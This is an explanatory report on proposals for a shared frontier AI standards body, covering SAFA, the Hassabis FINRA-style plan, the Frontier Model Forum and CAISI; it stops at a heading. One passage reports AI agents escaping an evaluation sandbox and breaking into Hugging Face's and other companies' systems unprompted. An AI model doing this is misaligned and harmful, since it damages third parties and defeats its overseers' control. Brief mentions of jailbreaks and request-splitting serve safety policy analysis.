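# Proposals for a shared standards body among frontier AI developers: purpose, membership and structure

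## What a standards body is and how frontier AI safety rules are set today

A shared standards body for frontier AI is a proposed organisation that would write common safety rules or test methods for the companies building the most capable general-purpose AI models. People in the field call these models frontier models and the companies frontier developers, but disagree about which models qualify. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, proposed a body that AI companies would fund and the US government would oversee. By late September Google and its rivals OpenAI and Anthropic were planning one without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). It is provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA.

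Each developer currently writes its own safety rules. Governments test some models before release, with the developers' consent. But developers and governments have not agreed on which capabilities a model must never have or how to test for them.

### Kinds of standard, and who makes them

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines a standard as a document that sets out rules or characteristics for repeated use and that a recognised body has approved by consensus. Most standards are voluntary until a law, a contract or a large customer requires compliance.

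A technical standard sets the design or format of something so that products from different makers work together. An AI example is the C2PA specification, which defines how software attaches a signed record of origin to an image so that any compatible program can read whether an AI tool made the image.

A performance standard sets a required result and lets the maker choose the method. For frontier AI, it might be a limit on how much a model may help an untrained person make a chemical weapon. Developers have no shared limit of this kind today, though people are building tests that could support one. In October 2026, Scale AI, a data and evaluation company, published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help government agencies judge the risk of AI models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). A benchmark produces only a score,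 and it becomes a performance standard when someone with the authority to do so decides which score is too high.

A process standard governs how an organisation works. The best-known one for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023. A company that follows it assigns responsibility for AI risks, assesses them, keeps records and audits itself. A company could comply in full and still release a dangerous model, because the requirements cover how the company manages risk and not what the model can do.

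Among the several kinds of organisation that produce standards is the standards consortium, which companies in a single industry form and fund. For example, the members of the Bluetooth Special Interest Group write the specification for Bluetooth radios. A manufacturer must put its product through the group's qualification process before selling it under the Bluetooth name, but the group has little power over manufacturers that do not need the name.

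A self-regulatory organisation (SRO) has more power. It is a private body that makes and enforces rules for its own industry, usually under a government agency's supervision. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the SRO for US brokerage firms, writes rules for its members, inspects them and can fine or expel them. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. Hassabis used FINRA as his model, and SAFA's planners reportedly did too. But Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, noted that the companies had first wanted federal oversight, and without it SAFA would lack the government supervision that FINRA has.

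Conformity assessment means checking whether a product or company meets a standard. The maker, a customer or an independent third party can do it. Outsiders trust third-party assessment most, provided that the assessor is competent and does not depend too heavily on the company it assesses.

### Four separate jobs

Proposals for AI oversight often combine four jobs: writing the rules, testing against them, certifying the testers and punishing breaches. Older industries tend to split them up. For a power strip in an American workplace, a non-profit, UL Standards & Engagement, writes the safety standard, and a private laboratory tests the strip against it. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, a federal agency, decides which laboratories are qualified to do this testing. It can also fine an employer who uses equipment that no approved laboratory has passed.

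Writing good rules for frontier models takes technical knowledge, and the companies that develop the models hold much of it. A tester needs deep access to the model and enough independence from its developer to report unfavourable results. Whoever certifies the testers must have the trust of the people who will rely on the results. Punishing a company requires either legal power or control over something the company needs, such as a licence, a market or a trademark. An industry-run body might therefore be well placed to write rules but poorly placed to punish companies that break them.

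On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). The companies agreed to run internal controls on their models, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and appoint a committee of independent directors to oversee the auditors' reports. These commitments all concern testing, mostly of a company's procedures. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the text contains no detailed technical standards for the auditor to apply and does not identify the auditors. The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", also provides for no penalties, government certification or federal agency to supervise compliance.

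### The developers' own frameworks

Most rules that now apply to frontier models come from developers' safety frameworks. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which model capabilities would be dangerous and which safeguards it will add if a model reaches them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

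The three work in the same basic way. Each company picks a danger, such as help with biological weapons, and describes the level of capability at which it would become serious. Its staff test new models for signs that they are near that level. If a model reaches it, the company tightens security around the model's parameters (the trained numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy), restricts what users can do with the model, or delays its release. The company's own leadership makes the final decision.

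Beyond that mechanism, the frameworks differ. For example, the versions the companies published in 2025 treated cyberattacks in three ways.

| Framework | Treatment of cyberattack capability | Consequence of reaching the level |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Two levels. "High": the model can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of significant software flaws. "Critical": among other things, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help. | At High, safeguards before release. At Critical, safeguards during development as well. |
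| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | One level for help to attackers: enough assistance with high-impact attacks to add harm on a severe scale. | Stronger security for the model, and a review of the case for its safety before release. |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (May 2025) | No formal threshold. Anthropic listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate. | None fixed in advance. |

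Under those texts, the three companies would have judged the same model, with the same test results, in different ways. If it could automate attacks on well-defended networks, OpenAI would have had to class it as High and hold it back until safeguards were ready. Google DeepMind would have had to estimate how much extra harm attackers could do with it, and reasonable people might differ on that estimate. Anthropic had set no threshold and would have decided case by case. Without that threshold, an outsider could not compare the three companies and tell which was keeping to the stricter rule. This does not prove that Anthropic was less careful, since it tested its models for hacking skill anyway and published results.

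Each company can also change its framework without anyone's consent, and all three have done so. California's SB 53 now requires developers above set thresholds of both computing power and revenue to publish a safety framework. The state's attorney general can seek civil penalties from any of these developers that violates its own framework, however weak or strict that framework is.

### Government testing

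The main civilian tester in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). By October 2026 the center's official name had changed to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

CAISI tests AI models under agreements with their developers. It signed its first testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The new agreements provide for evaluations before release and research on AI security, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security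 Testing*. CAISI has no licensing power to stop a release.

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, according to an Associated Press story in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The administration hired a director in April 2026 and dismissed him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. People in the industry have complained that the office lacks the expertise and money to examine increasingly complex models, ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reported. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. In June, a committee of the House of Representatives advanced a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte that would write CAISI into law and authorise its funding, as described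 in Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

CAISI's independence is in question too. In October the White House was preparing to move three senior CAISI officials to work under two presidential advisers, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. An unnamed White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics quoted by ABC News fear that political staff could alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the industry. Others expect closeness to the president to bring CAISI prominence and perhaps money.

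The same story describes CAISI as having stopped publishing its research, and Congress began asking in August why its reports on the safety of particular AI systems had stopped appearing. CAISI was, however, still helping to write test methods in public. Its partnership with Scale AI produced DualChem in late October, and on 24 November the office asked for public comment on a draft document, which it announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("Uplift" means the extra ability a person gains from using a model.) But test methods are a poor substitute for test results for anyone trying to learn whether a given model is safe.

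Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, does similar work and likewise depends on developers for early access. In late 2024 the British and American offices jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published their findings. Private firms also evaluate models, but the developers choose which firms. According to La Nación's longer version of the Associated Press story, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, developers can limit these firms' access and dispense with their evaluations.

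### The executive order of 2 June 2026

Trump added a second federal channel on 2 June 2026, when he signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. He had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026).

Section 3 of the order gave a group of agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to create a classified process for measuring how capable AI models are at cyber operations and a voluntary framework for developers. The process includes a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles signals intelligence, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. Under the framework, a developer may ask whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer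 may give the government access to it under confidentiality and security terms, and help the government choose "trusted partners" who will receive the model early to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The access lasts for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to those other trusted partners, and public release may come later. Under the order, the section does not authorize any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit for new models. The threshold covers cyber capability alone, so a model dangerous only for its knowledge of biology would not meet it.

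In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), published by the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, Mingyan Liu objected that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges models against it. She argued that with no qualified outsider involved, nobody is in a position to catch errors. The order also gives no criteria for becoming a trusted partner. Liu proposed that federally funded research centres, which take no money from the developers they would assess, act as third-party assessors, that NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners, and that cleared federal officials keep the final decision. She conceded that the extra step would take time and resources but thought this manageable, since the centres already hold defence contracts and have secure facilities.

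Some of the secrecy may be justified. If the agencies published their cyber tests, a developer could train a model to do well or badly on them, and attackers would learn which skills the government considers most dangerous. This concern mostly doesn't count against Liu's proposal, because her assessors could work with classified material. A standards body without cleared staff could not check the NSA's threshold at all and would have to set its own.

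### Why pressure for common rules rose in 2026

Hassabis tied the timing of his proposal to Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced cyber capabilities. He called it a "warning shot" in an interview for the Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog*, but he was more worried about what might follow, particularly biological threats. He said models were not yet good enough to pose such threats but might be in a couple of years.

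The US government's response to the new cyber capabilities gave the companies their own reason to want settled rules. The administration, which had championed deregulation, intervened twice in the summer to restrict or delay access to new models, first over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* described this as improvised regulation. It seemed to surprise other governments, whose countries depend on American models. Google was also in talks with officials about its next releases, and Hassabis said in an interview that doing this "in an ad hoc fashion isn't very sustainable in the longer term". A developer that cannot predict what officials will ask for may prefer a known test with a fixed time limit, even if the test is demanding.

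Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code for other developers. The agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instruction) had got out of their test environment during an evaluation of hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out.

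The incident changed the argument in two ways. Public debate about dangerous models had focused largely on people misusing them, but no person had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. The attack also harmed another company during testing, before any release, so rules that take effect only when a model goes on sale would have come too late. Anthropic reported that its agents had also broken into other companies' systems, which made it harder to treat the incident as one company's lapse.

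Hassabis had been preparing his proposal for months and gave a different reason for it, so the break-in does not explain it. The break-in's influence is clearer in the autumn. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese account of The Information's reporting on SAFA, lists the break-in among the events that made Google, OpenAI and Anthropic's plan more urgent. The other causes it gives are political. The White House had considered a joint public-private body and drafted an order for it, but the effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia objected in public. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards within the industry before the government went further.

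### July to December 2026

Hassabis published his proposal in July 2026, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI both praised it. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in an essay for slower frontier development, and Hassabis replied by pointing to his July plan. The next day The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies had been discussing a joint body since before the essay. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026), and the name SAFA became public on 24 September, five days before the White House accord. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton (Hindustan Times, *After White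 House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*). On 30 November the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI separately renewed their calls for tighter rules, citing their companies' decisions to pause the testing and release of some models (Grande, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*). On 3 December administration officials met the accord's signatories and agreed with them that each company would form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards for its internal controls in place by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*).

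## The joint bodies AI companies already have

Frontier developers already cooperate on safety through their own non-profit, the Frontier Model Forum. They and hundreds of other companies also belong to consortia that write technical specifications and benchmarks for AI. A new standards body would overlap with several of these organizations.

### The Frontier Model Forum: members, board and money

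Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), which the Forum's executive director gave to a House subcommittee in June 2026, lists the same six members. Elon Musk's xAI, which signed the White House accord in September, was not among them.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* lists three tasks: to identify good safety practices and support the development of standards, to advance the science of AI safety, and to help companies, governments and researchers share information. The Forum concentrates on severe dangers, mainly cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the American tax category for trade associations, but it has a policy against lobbying.

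For membership, the Forum counts a general-purpose model as a frontier model if it beats every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, either on ordinary benchmarks or on tests of high-risk capabilities. A company can therefore qualify even if its newest model trails its rivals' newest. The Forum chose a broad definition to bring in more companies with something to contribute. Because models improve so quickly, several developers outside the six could probably pass this test.

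The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*, as it stood in September 2024, requires more than technical ability from applicants. A company must publicly acknowledge that frontier models endanger public safety and society, and must publish its guidelines for assessing and reducing those dangers. It must show that its internal safety reviews can delay or suspend a release, and that it supports outside research and third-party evaluation. It must also take part in the Forum's work and help pay for it for at least three years. These entry conditions do not provide for rechecking or expelling members, though the Forum's bylaws may.

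An operating board made up of the members' representatives oversees the executive director. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report* (2025) lists six directors, one from each company, and at least four of them work in policy or external affairs. At the launch, the founders promised an advisory board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives" (Frontier Model Forum, *Our purpose*). The Forum's current governance summary lists only the executive director and the operating board, so outsiders seem to have no formal part in running it.

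Members' fees fund the Forum. It took in $2 million in its 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, and between 55 and 61 percent of its spending went to programmes. The annual report does not include the number of staff. The Forum's 2025 income was less than a third of CAISI's annual budget, and it could not take on testing like CAISI's without far larger fees.

### What the Forum has produced

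Most of the Forum's output is written guidance. Its technical reports explain how to assess a model's capabilities, set thresholds, design safeguards and use third-party assessors. Shorter briefs cover particular dangers. One from March 2025 sorts the results of biological safety tests into those a developer should publish, those it should share only with trusted experts and those it should keep private. A standards body that published test results would need a similar rule, because a detailed account of what a model knows about pathogens could help an attacker.

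Another brief, from May 2025, comes closest to a shared performance standard. It describes an emerging consensus among companies on the level of biological capability at which a model may need further assessment or stronger safeguards, but the members did not commit to a single test or score. They were further apart on cyberattacks. The Forum had published a brief and a technical report on setting thresholds by the end of 2025, yet three of its members treated cyber capability in three different ways throughout that year, as compared in the previous section. The Forum published a report on managing advanced cyber risks in February 2026.

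Some of this guidance may reach a formal standards committee. Meserole cited a project at INCITS, an American committee for information technology standards, on a framework for managing risks specific to frontier AI. Judging by its title, the project would produce a process standard rather than a limit on capabilities.

The Forum's second product is an information-sharing agreement that all its members signed in March 2025. It covers model flaws such as jailbreaks (inputs that make a model ignore its safeguards), outsiders' attempts to break into or manipulate models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum spent about a year working out the scope with the companies' experts and lawyers, according to its announcement, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The legal work was a large part of the achievement because rivals who exchange sensitive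 information risk breaking antitrust law.

Members have used the agreement to exchange security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, among other things, according to the Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update*. Sharing jailbreaks is useful because one that works on one company's model often works on another's. The Forum had also used shared material to write guidance and build test datasets for prompts that could serve either legitimate or harmful work in biology and cybersecurity. But the update gives no figures or specific cases, so outsiders cannot tell whether members share most of their findings or only a few.

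*Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that grades AI companies on safety, called the agreement narrowly scoped. Sharing is also voluntary, so the agreement does not require a member to tell the others if it discovers that its own agents have broken into another company's systems. Hugging Face, whose systems were broken into this way in July 2026, was not a member of the Forum. The Forum had announced in February that it planned to try sharing with non-members, but would start with other frontier developers.

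The third product is research. In late 2023 the founding companies and several philanthropic donors set up the AI Safety Fund with $12 million. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in a second round in November 2025. The Meridian Institute, which had run the fund, announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum then began managing the fund itself.

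One grant paid for the Virology Capabilities Test, which the research group SecureBio built to test whether a model can help someone solve practical problems in a virus laboratory. It has 322 expert-checked questions, many with original photographs and micrographs. Another grant paid Nemesys Insights to write about 1,000 prompts that follow the steps of a bacterial attack, so testers can see which step a model helps with most. A standards body would need these materials.

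The Forum's published mandates do not include testing members' models, and they give it no power to delay a release or fine a member. It also does not accredit the outside firms that developers hire as evaluators. If a member ignores its reports, the Forum has little public recourse. The founders designed it this way, and this has probably helped keep close competitors in the same organisation for three years, partly because membership restricts them so little.

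### Consortia that write AI specifications and benchmarks

MLCommons is the industry body that does the most testing. It is a non-profit consortium of companies and academics, run by a board of directors and supported by members' dues. It first became known for MLPerf, a benchmark of how fast computers run AI. In December 2024 it released AILuminate, which tests how chatbots respond to about 24,000 prompts in twelve categories of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm and weapons of mass destruction. MLCommons keeps half of the prompts secret so that developers cannot train their models on them. Software evaluates the answers, and each system gets one of five grades, from poor to excellent. In the first round, MLCommons graded models from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, among others.

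AILuminate shows that an industry consortium can grade its own members' products and publish the results. But it measures how often a chatbot gives unsafe answers, while frontier safety tests try to measure what a model could do for a determined attacker who has got past its safeguards. A model capable of planning a serious cyberattack could still get a high grade on AILuminate if it refused requests to do so.

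The Coalition for Secure AI, founded in July 2024, works on the security of AI systems. Sponsoring companies fund it and sit on its governing board. Early sponsors included Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI. OASIS Open, an older standards organisation, hosts the coalition. The coalition publishes guidance and open-source tools, for instance on how a company can check that nobody has tampered with the models and data it gets from others. Adoption is hard to measure because no company has to prove that it follows the guidance.

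The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity writes the C2PA specification for signed records of an image's origin. Its paying members include Adobe, the BBC, Google and Microsoft, and OpenAI has a seat on the steering committee, according to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*. OpenAI and Adobe attach the records to images that their AI tools make, and several camera makers build the specification into their products. Since 2025 the coalition has also run a conformance programme, which reviews products against the specification, lists those that pass and can later remove them. This gives the coalition a little of the power that the Bluetooth group has, because a camera maker that wants other companies' software to trust its records has a reason to comply.

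The Agentic AI Foundation oversees software conventions that let AI agents work with other programs. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, created it in December 2025. Its best-known specification is the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024 as a common way to connect AI applications to outside tools and data. The current version dates from 28 July 2026. The foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* describes it as a break with earlier versions, meant to make the protocol easier to run across many servers.

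Members that pay more to join the Agentic AI Foundation get more say in its governance. A platinum membership costs $350,000 and guarantees a seat on the governing board. All eight platinum memberships appear to be taken, since the fee schedule marks the tier as unavailable. Gold members pay $200,000 and may nominate someone for election to a shared seat. Membership has still grown quickly, from 247 in August 2026 to 305 in October, according to EconoTimes' *Agentic AI Foundation Reaches 305 Members as Quarterly Counts Diverge* (2026). The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) named the Chinese company Ant Group, the Gates Foundation and Royal Bank of Canada among the new gold members.

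The foundation's rapid growth is weak evidence that developers would readily join a body that set limits on dangerous capabilities. A company benefits immediately from adopting the Model Context Protocol because its product then works with everyone else's, but accepting a limit on dangerous capabilities may force it to delay a product while its competitors go ahead.

The newest of these groups, the Appia Foundation, focuses on conformity assessment. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced it on 17 June with 13 initial members, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mastercard and Siemens. Anthropic, Amazon and Meta were not among them. Appia plans to turn general standards, such as those from ISO, into criteria an assessor can check. One layer of its specifications would set the requirements, and another would explain how to assess them.

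Clubic's *Comment la fondation Appia (ARM, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft...) compte imposer ses règles* illustrates Appia's plan with the example of a recruitment tool. One company builds the language model, a second adapts it to rate job applicants, a contractor connects it to the employer's records, and the employer's staff configure it. If an auditor or a rejected applicant asks for proof that the tool meets the law, it is unclear who should answer. Under the plan, each company would show that its part met the relevant criteria, and the next company could reuse that evidence instead of reassessing everything.

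Clubic also pointed out that the founders would be writing rules they must follow. The founders include Nemko, which sells assessments, and Armilla AI, an insurer that stands to gain if AI systems become easier to certify and therefore to insure. In Appia's defence, the Linux Foundation's rules provide for shared intellectual property and open governance, and Appia plans an advisory council with members from universities, governments and civil society. Appia had not yet written its specifications at launch, so it had no adopters.

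| Body | Writing rules | Testing against them | Certifying testers | Punishing breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Guidance on thresholds, tests and safeguards | No, but funds outsiders who build tests | No | No published power |
| MLCommons | Benchmarks, including AILuminate | Yes, for unsafe chatbot answers | No | No, beyond publishing a low grade |
| Coalition for Secure AI | Security guidance | No | No | No |
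| Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity | Specification for records of origin | Reviews products | No | Can remove a product from its list |
| Agentic AI Foundation | Specifications for connecting agents | No safety testing | No | No |
| Appia Foundation | Planned criteria for assessors | Leaves this to third parties | None announced | None announced |

No industry body certifies the people who test frontier models for their most dangerous capabilities, and none can penalise a developer for releasing a model it should have held back. No industry body tests unreleased models for these capabilities, so government offices and hired evaluators do that work. The Frontier Model Forum writes guidance on these capabilities, but its members have not turned it into a limit that all of them must respect.

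### Whether to extend the Forum instead

SAFA's planners hope to fill some of these gaps with a new organisation. The alternative is to give the Forum more to do. Its members could agree to a common threshold for each dangerous capability, have an outside tester check every model before release, and suspend any member that refused. They could also appoint directors from outside the industry and raise the fees to pay for these changes.

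The Forum already has a mandate to support the development of standards, a confidential channel that the companies' lawyers have approved, and three years of drafts on the questions a new body would have to settle. Its members include Amazon, Meta and Microsoft as well as the three companies behind SAFA. If those three wrote a standard by themselves, they would have to persuade the others to accept rules they had not helped write.

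Meserole made a version of this argument to Congress, urging policymakers to strengthen existing channels because building on trusted relationships would be "faster and more effective than standing up new institutions from scratch". But he was talking about sharing information, months before SAFA became public, and he said he was not advocating particular policies. His reasoning applies more easily to writing standards than to enforcing them, since a company may trust the Forum because it has no power over its members.

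Having too many bodies is also a risk. OpenAI says it takes part in at least nine standards groups and similar efforts, including Appia. SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026) reported that another industry group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, appeared in July 2026. All of these groups need some of the same experts. According to 李, someone who had worked with the Forum doubted that groups like SAFA really solve the problem, and observed that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by founding a new institution. The criticism would also apply to enlarging the Forum if the companies only want to appear active.

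One serious difficulty with extending the Forum is that Meta has a seat on the board, and Mark Zuckerberg publicly opposed the joint public-private body that the White House had considered. Another is that, if the Forum needs unanimity to change its rules, it could not adopt a standard stricter than its most reluctant member would accept. Three willing companies could move sooner on their own, but they would cover fewer models.

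The other difficulty is that enforcement powers could discourage members from sharing information. A company that finds a serious flaw in its own model can now tell the Forum without much fear of the consequences, but its lawyers would advise more caution if the Forum could suspend it. The Forum could put enforcement in a separate arm, with its own staff and directors and no access to the shared material. But that arm would need nearly everything a new organisation needs, including testers, money and independent leadership, so the arrangement would mainly save legal paperwork.

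The case for using the Forum is therefore strongest for writing the rules, where its drafts and wider membership are most useful. Testing and punishment require money and independence that it lacks, and a new body would lose little by starting from scratch on them.

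## A body funded by industry and overseen by government

Under the best-known plan for a new body, AI companies would provide money and expertise, and the government would oversee it. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed it in an essay published on 14 July 2026, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Mark Thomas, who studied AI governance at Harvard Law School, had already proposed a federally supervised self-regulatory organization for AI in April, and Google had published its own version in June, according to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026). Hassabis spent months briefing the Trump administration, rival developers and European officials before publishing his essay, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. He hoped to have the body running before the end of the year.

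### The design

The United States would establish the body, either as a public-private partnership under federal oversight or as a self-regulatory organization like FINRA. Hassabis did not name the agency that would supervise it.

The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, who publish their models for others to use and modify. Hassabis told Axios that industry and government would have seats but independent members would hold a majority. Some of those independent members would be winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. He did not explain who would appoint the board's members.

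Most of the money would probably come from industry. The body would need a lot of it to compete with developers for researchers and to pay for the computing power for large-scale tests. Hassabis gave no figure for the total cost and no formula for dividing it.

The body would choose benchmarks and set threshold scores to decide which models to examine. A model that reached the thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", and its developer would become a "Frontier Lab". An open-weight model from China would qualify if it scored high enough, while a start-up or university with a weaker model would be exempt. The body would update the benchmarks as models improved. Thomas would start with a cruder measure, covering any developer that had trained a model using at least 10^26 floating point operations (single steps of arithmetic). He conceded that this measures the scale of training, not what the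 model can do.

The body would encourage Frontier Labs to publish model cards, which are documents giving a model's technical details. It would also encourage them to keep their internal cybersecurity strong, vet key staff and put enough resources into safety and security research. Hassabis proposed no penalty for labs that neglected these practices. He expected labs to be motivated partly by prestige, since being designated a Frontier Lab would show that a company mattered.

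Each lab would also share its new models with the body up to 30 days before release. The body's staff would measure what a model could do in cybersecurity, biology and other high-risk fields. Where national security was involved, they would work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories, which are government research centres. The staff could test AI agents for signs of deception and attempts to get around safety guardrails. They would also check for good practice, such as watermarks on AI-generated images and model reasoning written in words a person can read.

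The tests would change often, perhaps every quarter at first, and the body would retire any that became outdated or too easy. Developers would help write the early tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret, to stop developers from training models on them. The plan relies on such tests to distinguish dangerous models from safe ones, but whether they can is disputed.

Sharing models would be voluntary at first. Hassabis wrote that once the assessment had proved "effective and robust", "formalisation could quickly follow". A frontier model would then have to pass the assessment before its developer could deploy it in the US market. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs. He did not explain who would make that decision, how anyone would check that the labs had slowed down, or how they could agree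 to it without breaking antitrust law.

### One model's path through the review

Suppose a company called Alder plans to release a model, Alder 3, on 1 June. Alder runs the qualifying benchmarks and finds that the model scores above the thresholds. (Hassabis did not specify who would run them, but it would probably have to be the developer, since the body would not have the model yet.)

In the voluntary phase, Alder gives the body access on 2 May. Staff ask the model to find flaws in software and break into a practice network. Scientists at a National Laboratory check whether the model could help a novice grow a dangerous virus. On 20 May they report that Alder 3 refuses direct questions about this but answers when a user splits the request into harmless-looking pieces. Alder spends three weeks repairing the safeguard, the body tests the model again, and the release slips to mid-June. If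 someone finds another critical flaw in August, Alder and the body work on it together.

Alder could also ignore the finding and release the model on 1 June without breaking any rule. Officials might respond with an improvised order of the kind they had used against Anthropic. Customers might stay away if they heard about the result, but Hassabis did not say whether the body would publish its findings.

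Once the review is mandatory, the same finding keeps Alder 3 off the US market until the model passes. Alder may believe that the test is wrong, but Hassabis described no appeal. He also did not explain whether Alder could start selling the model if the staff needed more than 30 days to finish. Thomas called enforcement the least developed part of the proposals for a supervised SRO. Under his own plan, a developer could appeal to the body's board, then to the supervising agency and finally to a federal court.

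Even if the review were mandatory, Alder's staff could use the model beforehand, because the condition applies to deployment in the market. Such a review would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. To close this gap, Thomas would also require tests for models that a developer uses only internally.

If Alder published the model's parameters for anyone to download, it could not recall the copies. Working with the body on flaws after release would then achieve little, so the check in May would be the last good chance to catch the problem.

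A foreign Alder would face the same test, but ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* pointed out that access to the US market is the only reason Hassabis gave for such a company to submit to it. That may be reason enough for many companies. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, compared the body to the US Food and Drug Administration, whose decisions drug regulators in many other countries rely on in practice. He added that a government building a model for its own military would not care about American customers, so the body would have no power over it.

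### The case for the design

Hassabis began his argument by writing that commercial and geopolitical competition was driving progress faster than anyone's understanding of the technology could keep up with, and that the field was not taking the time to get the next step right. A company that stops alone for a month of testing loses ground to its rivals. If all the companies stop for the same test, none loses ground, but in the voluntary phase this works only if nearly all of them take part.

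Supporters think an industry-funded body could do the testing better than a government office, largely because it could pay more. Thomas puts the cost of a good AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year, so CAISI's annual budget would pay for about ten. In theory Congress could let a federal agency pay such salaries and raise money from the industry. Thomas argues that Congress has never given an ordinary regulator both freedoms, but has repeatedly given them to SROs in fields as different as futures trading, grid reliability and horse racing.

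A private body could also move faster than a federal agency, which usually has to publish a proposed rule and collect comments before adopting it. Hassabis wanted new tests every few months. Developers would also gain some predictability. According to Axios, Anthropic spent two and a half weeks in June negotiating the release of models that an export-control order had frozen overnight, with no established procedure for either side to follow.

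Industry funding is also politically attractive because taxpayers would not have to pay for the tests. But it creates a conflict of interest, and critics have long accused FINRA of going easy on the firms that fund it.

Government oversight is meant to supply the authority that the Frontier Model Forum lacks. In a supervised SRO, membership is compulsory, the rules bind members with the force of law, and a public agency can direct or veto what the organisation does. Hassabis's body would have little of this authority at the start. Until the review became mandatory, it would have better-paid staff and more computing power than CAISI but, like CAISI, no ability to stop a release. Thomas thinks a full version would need an act of Congress.

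### Who endorsed it, and how firmly

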